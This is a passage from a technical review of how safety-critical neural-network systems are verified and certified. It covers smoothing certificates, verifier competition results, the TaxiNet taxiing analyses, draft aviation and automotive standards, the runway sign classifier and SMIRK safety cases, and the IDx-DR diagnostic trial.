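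More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify, as the ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 show.

| Noise σ | Accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in these experiments. A faster version predicts a class without certifying a radius, and abstains unless one class is clearly ahead in the vote. At the lowest noise level, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies of each image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Many of these abstentions therefore result more from having few votes than from the image being difficult.

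This abstention rule limits the chance of returning a class other than the one an unlimited vote would choose. The unlimited vote's choice may still be wrong, so the rule does not bound selective risk. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can push an image towards a tied vote and force the system to abstain. On final approach, that would leave the crew without guidance.

Al Makdah and colleagues prove that a classifier that abstains on a wider range of inputs makes fewer errors on attacked images but has a higher "nominal error" on ordinary ones. The theorem follows almost directly from their definitions, since nominal error counts every abstention as an error. The result is the familiar tradeoff between safety and availability, applied to the case of an attacker.

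### Exact and bounding verifiers

Smoothing replaces the original classifier with a vote and leaves a small chance that a certificate is false. Verifiers analyse the network's own arithmetic and are designed to produce proofs that carry no such risk. An exact verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds an image that violates it. A bounding verifier computes outer limits on the values that each layer can produce. If the limits on the final scores rule out every other class, the property holds; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

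Simple limits can be much too wide. Suppose that a value x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, that two neurons both copy it, and that a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that treats the copies as independent gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Better verifiers track such relationships. They also split the problem into cases, depending on whether each undecided neuron is on or off, and compute limits for each case. Thirty undecided neurons can produce about a billion cases, which is why exact answers can take so long.

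*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest, which show what these tools can currently do. The tasks included the following:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice from five aircraft measurements | 13,000 | Ten rules on the advice given |
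| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | Same class if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Same class under pixel changes of five sizes |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 2.5–3.8 million | Same class under small pixel changes |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | Same class after changes to one pixel, several or all |

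The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was used in only 18 tasks, some of which involved changing a single pixel, so it is less impressive than its size suggests.

Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be inaccurate. One set of tasks used networks trained to be easy to certify. The table gives the results for the standard-width versions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

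| Images and largest change to a pixel value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The ordinary ResNet-18 in the ShiftGuard experiment classified 93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Choosing the first network in this table instead would protect against tiny changes to the image but more than double the number of ordinary errors. That is a poor tradeoff for a landing aid unless deliberate attack is a leading hazard.

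Verifiers also have faults. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and had none. Ladner and colleagues would like future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. They also warn that many verifiers model networks with exact arithmetic, while real networks run with rounding, so borderline answers can differ between the proof and the onboard computer.

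### Fog, glare and a new scanner

The main objection to these certificates is that small pixel distances do not describe the changes images undergo in use. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of 1.16, the radius in the smoothing example, is less than one grey level out of 255 if spread evenly over all of them. Thin fog that lightens every value by 25 levels moves the image a distance of about 38, more than 30 times that radius. A new hospital scanner that alters the contrast could do the same. The certificate then no longer covers the image, even though it still shows the same runway or tumour.

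One response is to certify the network against meaningful changes instead. The designer describes the change with a few numbers, such as the camera's position or the density of the fog, and the verifier checks the network over a range of those numbers. The 2026 competition included several tasks of this kind.

In the MetaRoom tasks, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters had to recognise indoor objects while the camera moved by up to about 0.01 mm or turned by up to about 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a taxiing aircraft presumably shakes far more. Another set of tasks joined a classifier of handwritten digits to a network that generates slanted versions of each digit, to check whether the classifier reads all of them correctly.

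Image generators can represent larger changes. In one group of tasks, a generator draws a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the verifier checks that a second network recovers roughly that distance. Such a proof covers every scene the generator can draw within the chosen range, but not glare that it never learned to draw, so the designer still has to show that generated images resemble real ones. Verifiers cannot yet certify networks of practical size against realistic fog or a new scanner. Monitors that detect unfamiliar images cover those cases, but without proof.

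### From a confusion matrix to the edge of the taxiway

An engineer can ask how often a network's errors would cause an accident, rather than whether the network can be wrong. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The system's network, Boeing's TaxiNet, uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its heading. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line. The analysis leaves out the camera and the inside of the network.

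1. Divide distance and heading into a few bands. Each combination of bands is a state, and further states represent leaving the taxiway or turning too far.
2. Run the network on labelled images and count how often it reports each state when the aircraft is really in a given one. This table of counts is the confusion matrix. Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities.
3. Write the controller and the aircraft's motion as fixed rules, so that a true state and a reported state together determine the next true state.
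4. For each pair of states, add up the probabilities of all the reports that would take the aircraft from the first to the second.
5. Use PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps.

A smaller invented model shows how classifier errors accumulate. The aircraft is at the centre of the taxiway, at its edge or off it. At the centre, the network misreads 5% of images, and each misreading sends the aircraft to the edge. At the edge, it misreads 10%, and each misreading sends the aircraft off the taxiway. After a correct reading at either position, the aircraft is at the centre in the next step. Starting from the centre, the aircraft leaves the taxiway within two steps with a probability of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. Within 30 steps, the probability is about 13%. The aircraft leaves only after two misreadings in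 a row, which a per-image error rate alone would not show.

The full analysis also tests a runtime guard. The guard consists of rules, extracted from the trained network, that link patterns of internal values to wrong estimates. It rejects any image that matches one, and 82.1% of images pass. The published confusion matrices and model code imply these probabilities of leaving the taxiway:

| Number of steps | Without the guard | With the guard |
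|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 21% | 14% |

The guard more than halves the risk over four steps but removes only a third of it over 30, and the system is far from safe enough to use in either case. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), an earlier study, simulated more than 4,000 TaxiNet runs with random weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of them. It started up to 8 metres from the centreline and 30 degrees off course, so this figure is not directly comparable with the results for the guard.

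The guard rejects 18% of images, but the model's probability of aborting is only about one in a million because the system can try again with a new image after a rejection. If each attempt is independent, the probability of eight rejections in a row is about one in a million (0.179⁸).

Every probability in the confusion matrix is an estimate from a limited number of images. The analysis therefore uses a second program, FACT, to turn the uncertainty in those estimates into a confidence interval for the final result. This interval can be wide. If the 10% error rate at the edge in the invented model came from 10 errors in 100 images, its 95% interval would run from about 5% to 18%. The probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps would then be between about 7% and 22%.

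### The assumptions behind the result

Such a confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. The model also assumes that, given the aircraft's state, an error on one image does not make an error on the next more likely. This is doubtful because successive camera images are nearly identical. If an error at the centre raised the chance of another on the next image from 10% to 50% in the invented model, the average error rate would rise only from about 5% to 7%, but the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps would rise from 13% to 51%. The abort figure is even more sensitive to this assumption, because dirt on the lens that causes one rejection will probably cause the next eight.

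The other main assumption is that the test images are representative. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead in the dark, the network reported one particular heading error 621 times and the correct state 499 times.

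They then built a separate model for each kind of light and computed the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline within 40 steps. The figures are for the worst case among starting conditions that give the aircraft at least a 90% chance of being on the line and pointing straight.

| Light | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
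| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure assumes that the light changes at random from one step to the next, so an operator who relied on it would overestimate the risk in good light tenfold and greatly underestimate it in the dark. Modelling the two conditions separately also shows that limiting the ODD to good light would still leave a risk of 3%, which is too high.

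Operators cannot always predict the order of conditions, so Watson and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for any order. It assumes that the aircraft starts each stretch of taxiway within certain limits, that the error probability from there is at most ε for every kind of stretch, and that an aircraft that completes a stretch without error ends it within those limits. The probability of an error in k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If ε is 1%, the bound for ten stretches is 9.6%.

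Engineers can also monitor the assumptions while the system runs. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) combines the two methods for a similar aircraft system, with EASA's certification objectives in mind. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) proposes a monitor for each assumption in a proof and a formula that combines the monitors' confidence levels. In its example, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline, and the safety proof assumes that the vehicle's sonar networks make only small errors.

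The formula should include only the assumptions that matter at that moment. If the vehicle reports no obstacle, the danger is that it has missed one, and false alarms are irrelevant. The published formula swaps these two cases, so a monitor built from it would ignore missed obstacles when they are dangerous. Even with the formula corrected, the monitor has to estimate the true distance to an obstacle from sensors such as the sonar, and murky water can cause errors in both the monitor and the detector at the same time.

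## Certification exercises and safety cases in aviation and road vehicles

The proofs in the previous section depend on assumptions about lighting, error rates and simulated images that a verifier cannot check. A regulator deciding whether to approve a real system has to judge those assumptions together with the test results and the design. The aviation rules for that judgement are still in draft, so researchers have practised on demonstration systems. They have published enough detail about two of these, a classifier of runway signs and an emergency braking system called SMIRK, for outsiders to check the reasoning.

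### Draft rules for aircraft

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, because Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules must take them into account. They apply to cars in a similar way, through the law on vehicle approval.

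EASA responded in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Nine days later, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both the AI Act and the aviation law, to simplify how the AI Act takes effect. Public comments on EASA's notice closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second notice would apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

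Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA's account of the proposal. Developers would have to define each system's operational domain and show that the training, validation and test data represent it. Once a system is in service, organisations would have to track measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records. EASA would initially limit how critical an AI system can be. It would also prohibit networks from learning during operation, so every update would go through a controlled change process. Test evidence would lose value if a network kept changing after engineers had tested it.

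The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, this position would exclude every neural network in this field, because nobody can trace a network's weights to written requirements.

EASA's March 2024 concept paper gives more detailed guidance in four parts: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and "AI safety risk mitigation". The last part addresses architecture, covering supervision and other protective measures for risks that remain because developers cannot fully explain or assure the network. Torens and Gupta summarise the certification guidance on monitoring as two duties, which are to supervise environmental conditions during operation and to check that they match the training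 distribution. The ODD monitors and novelty detectors described earlier perform these tasks.

The successor paper of June 2026 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which EASA expects the human user may be remote or absent. The earlier paper already covers an image classifier that only advises a pilot, so these additions probably make little difference in that case.

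Engineers also need an agreed way to show compliance, which DO-178C provides for conventional software. For machine learning, two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are developing a joint standard, which they call ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. Their committee began work in 2019. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found the standard still unpublished on 2 October. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases is due in mid-2027.

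Until these documents are final, an applicant has to agree the requirements with EASA for each project. Requirements are similarly unsettled in the United States. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a government report on research from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Standards for road vehicles

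Carmakers have had published standards for longer. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a pedestrian detector can cause an accident without any fault, for example by missing someone against a low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios through measures such as better sensors, a narrower operational design domain (ODD) and handing control back to the driver. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must keep monitoring vehicles in use, since customers will meet scenarios that no test included.

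ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI components. It covers the network's safety requirements, data, architectural measures, testing, the assurance argument and monitoring in operation. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full international standard. Neither document sets a maximum error rate for a pedestrian detector, so each developer has to derive a figure and defend it in a safety case.

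### The runway sign classifier

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system built from neural networks could meet DO-178C itself at DAL C. The study predates EASA's proposed specifications and used detectors that were already old, but it is still useful because it goes through the certification objectives one at a time.

The system uses a forward-facing camera to find and read airport signs while an aircraft taxis. Dmitriev and colleagues describe three versions. The first shows the signs to the pilots and needs only DAL D. The second can warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to pass a holding position without permission, and needs DAL C. The third supports fully autonomous taxiing and would need DAL B or A. An earlier study covered the first version, and this study covered the second.

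The design has two channels and a comparator. Its requirements demand that the channels differ in almost every respect that a designer can control.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
| Internal network | DarkNet-19, 19 layers | ResNet-50, 50 layers |
| Method | One stage | Proposes regions, then classifies them |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |
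| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people built the two channels. The requirements also call for different electronic hardware, but the study did not install the networks on aircraft hardware.

For each image, the comparator checks whether both channels name the same sign and whether their boxes overlap by at least 0.32, again measured as the shared area as a fraction of the total area. If both conditions hold, it passes on the first channel's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

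### What the overlap threshold was for

Dmitriev and colleagues chose an overlap threshold of 0.32 to keep the system's availability above 95%. They measured the overlap between the two channels' boxes on the FlightGear test images and fitted a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α = 5.88 and β = 3.01.

The paper gives a mean of 0.66, which agrees with the parameters, and a standard deviation of 0.54, which does not. The standard deviation of a Beta distribution is

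√[αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1))]

and here that comes to 0.15. A distribution confined to the range from 0 to 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the printed figure must be a mistake. It does not affect the threshold. The fitted curve puts about 1.8% of overlaps below 0.32, and a stricter threshold of 0.39 would still have passed 95% of them. The slack may allow for images on which the channels name different signs.

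A threshold of 0.32 is a loose test of agreement. Two boxes of equal size overlap by 0.33 when one is shifted sideways by half its width, so the comparator would pass them. This might be acceptable for a sign whose exact position hardly matters, but the overlap distribution does not show how many wrong answers the comparator stops. To choose the threshold for safety, the team would have had to count the wrong answers the comparator passes and the right answers it rejects at each candidate value.

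Dmitriev and colleagues also suggest that the shape of the distribution supports the claim that the channels are dissimilar. Their conclusion describes the distribution as normal, although they fitted a skewed Beta curve. Neither shape is evidence of independent errors, because the boxes could follow a smooth distribution on easy images even if both channels misread the same faded sign.

### Twenty-three objectives

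At DAL C, DO-178C and its supplement on model-based development add 23 objectives that neural networks might affect and that the earlier DAL D study had not covered. Dmitriev and colleagues sorted them as follows.

| How the study met the objective | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 14 | Written requirements are verifiable; test results are correct |
| By testing the trained network instead of the program on its final hardware | 4 | The program complies with the design and is robust |
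| By appeal to the architecture | 5 | The design traces to the requirements; tests exercise all the code |

The detailed analysis relies on the architecture for only four of the last five objectives. The fifth concerns data and control coupling, which is how the parts of a program exchange data and trigger one another. According to the analysis, conventional methods could meet this objective, but the study did not apply them.

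Some of the 14 direct successes depend on a generous reading of DO-178C. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the image collections as high-level requirements and the trained networks as the detailed design. They test the networks on images to show that the design meets the requirements. For the objective that the design conform to standards, they rely on peer review of the networks. A reviewer can check the choice of layers and the training settings, but cannot find unwanted behaviour by reading millions of weights.

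The comparison also revealed gaps in EASA's guidance of the time. For example, the guidance had no objective for checking that the procedures for testing a network are correct, although a faulty procedure could make a bad network look good.

### Does the architecture make up for the missing objectives?

The four objectives that rely on the architecture all guard against unintended behaviour. The usual checks for it, traceability and test coverage, do not work on a network. According to the study, when one network does something unintended, a second, different network will produce a different output, so the comparator will catch the problem. The study uses the same argument to justify requiring only DAL D for each network, one level below the system as a whole.

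This argument requires the two channels to fail on different images. The study lists many differences in how the team built the channels, but the team never measured how often both were wrong on the same image. The work on coincident failures covered earlier gives good reason to doubt that different designs are enough. The team had already run both networks on the same test images to measure their overlap, so it could easily have counted the images on which both gave the same wrong answer.

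That count would have been weak evidence about real airports, however. Both simulators draw the same standard signs at the same three American airports. If both leave out an effect such as glare from a wet sign, two networks trained on separate collections can still fail together when it rains. The networks would also share a camera, so a dirty lens would degrade the input to both.

The data were sparse as well. The published traceability table, which links images to data requirements, covers 552 images. The requirements specify three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, height and sideways offset, which make 1,296 combinations, more than twice the number of images. Only 48 images show snow. Even if a channel classified all 48 correctly, and the images were independent, its error rate in snow could be as high as 6%. The four weather labels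 add up to 480 images, so at least 72 of the 552 have no weather label. The traceability tool should be good at exposing this kind of gap.

The second network reached an average precision of 100% on its test images, but with so few simulated images, its true error rate could still be far above what aviation would accept. Safety guidance for large aeroplanes calls for failures this severe to have a probability below about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

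Nobody tests conventional DAL C software to that rate either. Confidence in it comes largely from a disciplined development process, which includes the objectives that the architecture replaces. If developers drop those objectives because two channels fail independently, they need evidence of that independence, and the study gives only reasons to hope for it.

### Missed signs

A comparator that suppresses the output when the channels disagree is good at stopping false readings, but it does not prevent missed signs. For the version that warns or brakes at a holding position, a missed sign is the more dangerous failure. If both channels miss the sign, their outputs match and the comparator does not intervene. If only one channel misses it, the comparator suppresses the other channel's correct detection.

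If each channel independently misses 2% of signs, the system reports about 96% of them, fewer than either channel would alone. Letting either channel trigger the warning would raise this to 99.96%, but would produce nearly twice as many false warnings as a single channel. The invalid-output flag limits the harm because it shows the crew that the system is not giving an answer, but they may have little time to react, and an automatic brake would not activate.

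The operating limits also pose a problem for automatic braking. The data requirements cover signs between 10 and 16 metres from the camera. An aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a one-second delay can stop within 16 metres only from speeds up to about 6 metres per second, or 12 knots. Aircraft often taxi faster than that. The operational design domain would need either a low speed limit or images of signs much further away, where they cover fewer pixels and are harder to read.

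The study was a practice exercise, and no regulator approved the system. Its best contribution is the list of objectives, which shows where existing guidance still works and where it depends on an unproven claim. Dmitriev and colleagues planned to work next on robustness, out-of-distribution detection and the most critical version. Holzapfel, one of the team, co-wrote a 2024 safety assessment of an aircraft emergency braking system that uses machine learning. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) cites that assessment. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites the sign classifier study and proposes "safety nets" as a design-based route to certifying neural networks.

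### Run-time assurance

Another architecture places a simple, trustworthy monitor beside the complex function, which avoids the need to find a second network that makes different errors. The monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to become unsafe. The standards body ASTM International describes this pattern in F3269, which it first published in 2017 and revised in 2021.

1. The complex function, such as a neural network that steers the aircraft, runs normally.
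2. A safety monitor compares the state of the aircraft with fixed limits, using inputs that engineers have assured separately.
3. If the aircraft approaches a limit, a switch disconnects the complex function.
4. A recovery function takes over and brings the aircraft to a safe state, for example by braking.

Engineers develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level of rigour that the whole system needs. They can then develop the complex function to a lower level, because its errors become dangerous only if one of the simpler parts also fails. This design resembles Littlewood and Rushby's pairing of a complex channel with one simple enough to be perfect.

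The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the taxiway centreline and a steering error can move it sideways at up to 2 metres per second. Detecting the error and switching takes half a second, during which the aircraft can move 1 metre. Braking and straightening take another 1.5 seconds at an average sideways speed of 1 metre per second, which adds 1.5 metres. The monitor must therefore intervene by the time the aircraft is 5.5 metres from the centreline. A slower recovery would require a lower limit and cause more needless interventions.

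In 2020 Darren Cofer and colleagues published a demonstration of the pattern for a neural network that taxis an aircraft. Their system followed F3269, combined several kinds of monitor, and kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. This approach suits steering because position and speed define what is safe, and instruments other than the camera can measure both.

Reading a sign is harder to protect in this way because no simple limit can reveal a wrong classification, as with Goodloe's Persian cat. In the runway sign classifier, the comparator is simple enough to assure, but it checks the first network's output against that of a second network developed only to DAL D. A position-based monitor with an airport map could warn the crew near every holding position without reading any sign. Such a monitor would fit F3269 much better and make the classifier less important to safety.

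### How AMLAS builds a safety case

Dmitriev and colleagues organised their evidence around the objectives of DO-178C. A safety case instead breaks the overall claim of safety into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a six-stage method for doing this with machine learning components, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems).

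1. Scope: describe the component, the wider system, the operating environment and the safety requirements that the system places on the component.
2. Requirements: turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
3. Data: specify which data the component needs, and justify that the collected data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning: train the model, record the design choices and test it on data held back within the development team.
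5. Verification: test it independently, on data that the developers did not use.
6. Deployment: integrate the model, and check that it still meets its requirements in the full system and that the system can tolerate its errors.

Each stage produces documents and a standard argument pattern, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. AMLAS assumes that a separate safety process for the whole system has already identified the hazards. If that process overlooks a hazard, the component can satisfy every AMLAS requirement and still be dangerous.

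### SMIRK, a worked example

Markus Borg and colleagues in Sweden applied the whole method to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a commercial driving simulator. They publicly released the software and its safety case, and described both in *Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (2023). Few other developers of such systems have published a complete safety case.

SMIRK uses radar to track objects ahead and estimate the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder trained on images of pedestrians checks the contents of the detector's bounding box, and the car brakes only if the autoencoder does not flag them as unfamiliar.

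This arrangement reflects the team's view that needless braking is the main hazard. The driver remains responsible for braking, so a missed pedestrian leaves the car no less safe than one without SMIRK. Braking hard for something that is not there, however, could cause a rear-end collision. The autoencoder therefore serves mainly to prevent needless braking. In an automated car with no attentive driver, missed pedestrians would become a primary hazard, and the same chain of filters would be hard to justify.

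The safety requirements led to these targets for pedestrian recognition:

| Property | Target |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 metres | At least 93% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% |
| False detections within 80 metres | At most 1 per 1,000 images |
| Repeated misses | In 99% of sequences of five images, at most one image misses the pedestrian |
| Position | Within 50 centimetres |
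| Speed | At least 10 images a second |

The 80-metre range follows from the ODD. At the maximum speed of 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds.

Even with a miss rate of 7%, one missed image rarely matters. If the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 27 metres to stop from 70 km/h. That leaves roughly 2.6 seconds, or 26 images, to recognise the pedestrian before it must brake. The danger is a pedestrian whom the detector misses in many consecutive images, perhaps because of unusual clothing or posture.

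The target for repeated misses is therefore the important one, and also the strictest. If misses were independent and happened in 7% of images, about 4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more, four times the permitted share. To meet the target, the miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3%. If misses instead came in long runs, a detector could pass even if it never recognised 1% of pedestrians, so a safety case would also need an argument about who those pedestrians are likely to be.

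Borg and colleagues concluded from simulator tests that the component is safe within its ODD, which is deliberately minimal: a straight rural road in clear daylight, with a single pedestrian and no other traffic. They tested the rejection of unfamiliar objects with simple solid shapes such as cubes and spheres. This is an easy test for an autoencoder because such shapes look very different from a person. A statue, a deer or a person carrying a large box would be a much harder test. If the autoencoder rejected the person with the box, SMIRK would not brake.

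The safety case covers only SMIRK's recognition component in simulation, and Borg and colleagues do not claim that the system is fit for real roads. They do not show that the simulated images represent real ones or that the detector would stay accurate in traffic, rain or darkness. The radar and brakes would also need their own safety arguments. Readers can see these limits because the case is public and states its operational design domain (ODD) precisely. Extending the case to a city street would mean producing most of the evidence again, since the data requirements, targets and test scenarios all depend on the ODD.

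### Criticisms of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the experiment on independently written programs, argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. She would rather have developers spend their effort on hazard analysis, in which the analyst tries to find ways the system could cause harm.

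The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft supports this criticism. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger but did not. They had assumed that the type was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work largely as paperwork.

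The runway sign classifier work has a milder form of the same weakness. Its team set out to show that neural networks could reach DAL C, and took the spread of bounding-box overlaps as a sign that the channels were dissimilar. Someone trying to refute the claim would probably have started by counting the cases where the channels erred together.

Defenders of safety cases reply that every approval rests on an argument, whether or not anyone writes it down. A developer who follows a checklist, for example, assumes that the checklist is sufficient. Writing out the argument at least lets an outsider find the weak step, as with SMIRK's operational design domain. After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand, and written by people who know the aircraft. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases".

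In Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, reviewers look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. The developers record each defeater and either answer it with evidence or accept it openly as a remaining risk. For the sign classifier, one defeater would be that both networks misread the same faded sign. Comparing the networks' errors on photographs of faded signs would answer it, but listing differences between their programming languages would not.

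This reply is convincing as long as the reviewers are independent and have enough time. Otherwise, a developer can list a few weak objections, answer them all and appear thorough. There is little controlled evidence that safety cases, with or without defeaters, prevent more accidents than other methods of approval.

Untested assumptions are a separate problem, because doubts accumulate. If a safety case depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen proposed techniques for combining such judgements into an overall level of confidence, and found that each could give implausible results. A single confidence figure is therefore a poor basis for approval, and a list of the assumptions that would do the most harm if false is more useful to a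 regulator.

Operators can test some assumptions after approval. The performance indicators in EASA's proposal would suit this purpose if developers chose them to track assumptions in the safety case. Suppose the safety case for the sign classifier assumes that the comparator suppresses at most 5% of outputs. If the system at one airport suppresses 12% over a month, either the signs there differ from the test images or one channel has deteriorated. The operator would have grounds to switch the system off there until engineers found the cause, without waiting for an accident.

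## Clinical trials and reader studies

The runway sign classifier and SMIRK were tested on simulated images because nobody can put an unproven system in charge of thousands of real landings and count the accidents. Medicine can come much closer to such a test. A large screening programme examines tens of thousands of people a year for diseases that are common enough to count. Doctors can check the software against a better examination, such as a biopsy, and follow patients for years to find cases that screening missed. The error rates are also high enough to measure. Estimating a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points takes roughly 200 people who have the disease.

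Sensitivity is the medical name for recall. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a test clears.

### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that works without a clinician interpreting the image. It detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary care offices.

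IDx-DR has two stages. The first checks the photographs for focus, colour, exposure and the area of retina they show. If they fail, the operator has up to three attempts, then widens the patient's pupils with drops and has up to three more. Photographs that pass go to the second stage, where separate detectors search for different kinds of damage, such as bleeding and fatty deposits. A further program combines their outputs into one answer, either "more than mild retinopathy" or not.

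The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's results. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside contractor held the software so that the company could not alter it.

The team set targets in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The system detected 173 of 198 people with more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 others (89.5%, or 90.7% after correcting for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients). The formal test was less strict than the targets, because the team only had to rule out true values below 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not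 establish that true sensitivity is above 85%. Most of the people the system missed had less serious disease, and it flagged 37 of the 38 whose disease threatened their sight.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in this trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the more demanding reference diagnosis, the novice photographers and the absence of pre-selected patients. The drop is a good reason to be wary of laboratory figures for any classifier that has not been through a similar trial.

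### Patients without a usable photograph

These figures cover the 819 people for whom the system gave an answer, out of 852 who had a reference diagnosis, a coverage of 96.1%. They leave out 33 people whose photographs did not pass the first stage. Ten of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy, and the results depend on how an evaluator counts them.

| Treatment of the 33 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
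|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Counted as failures | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
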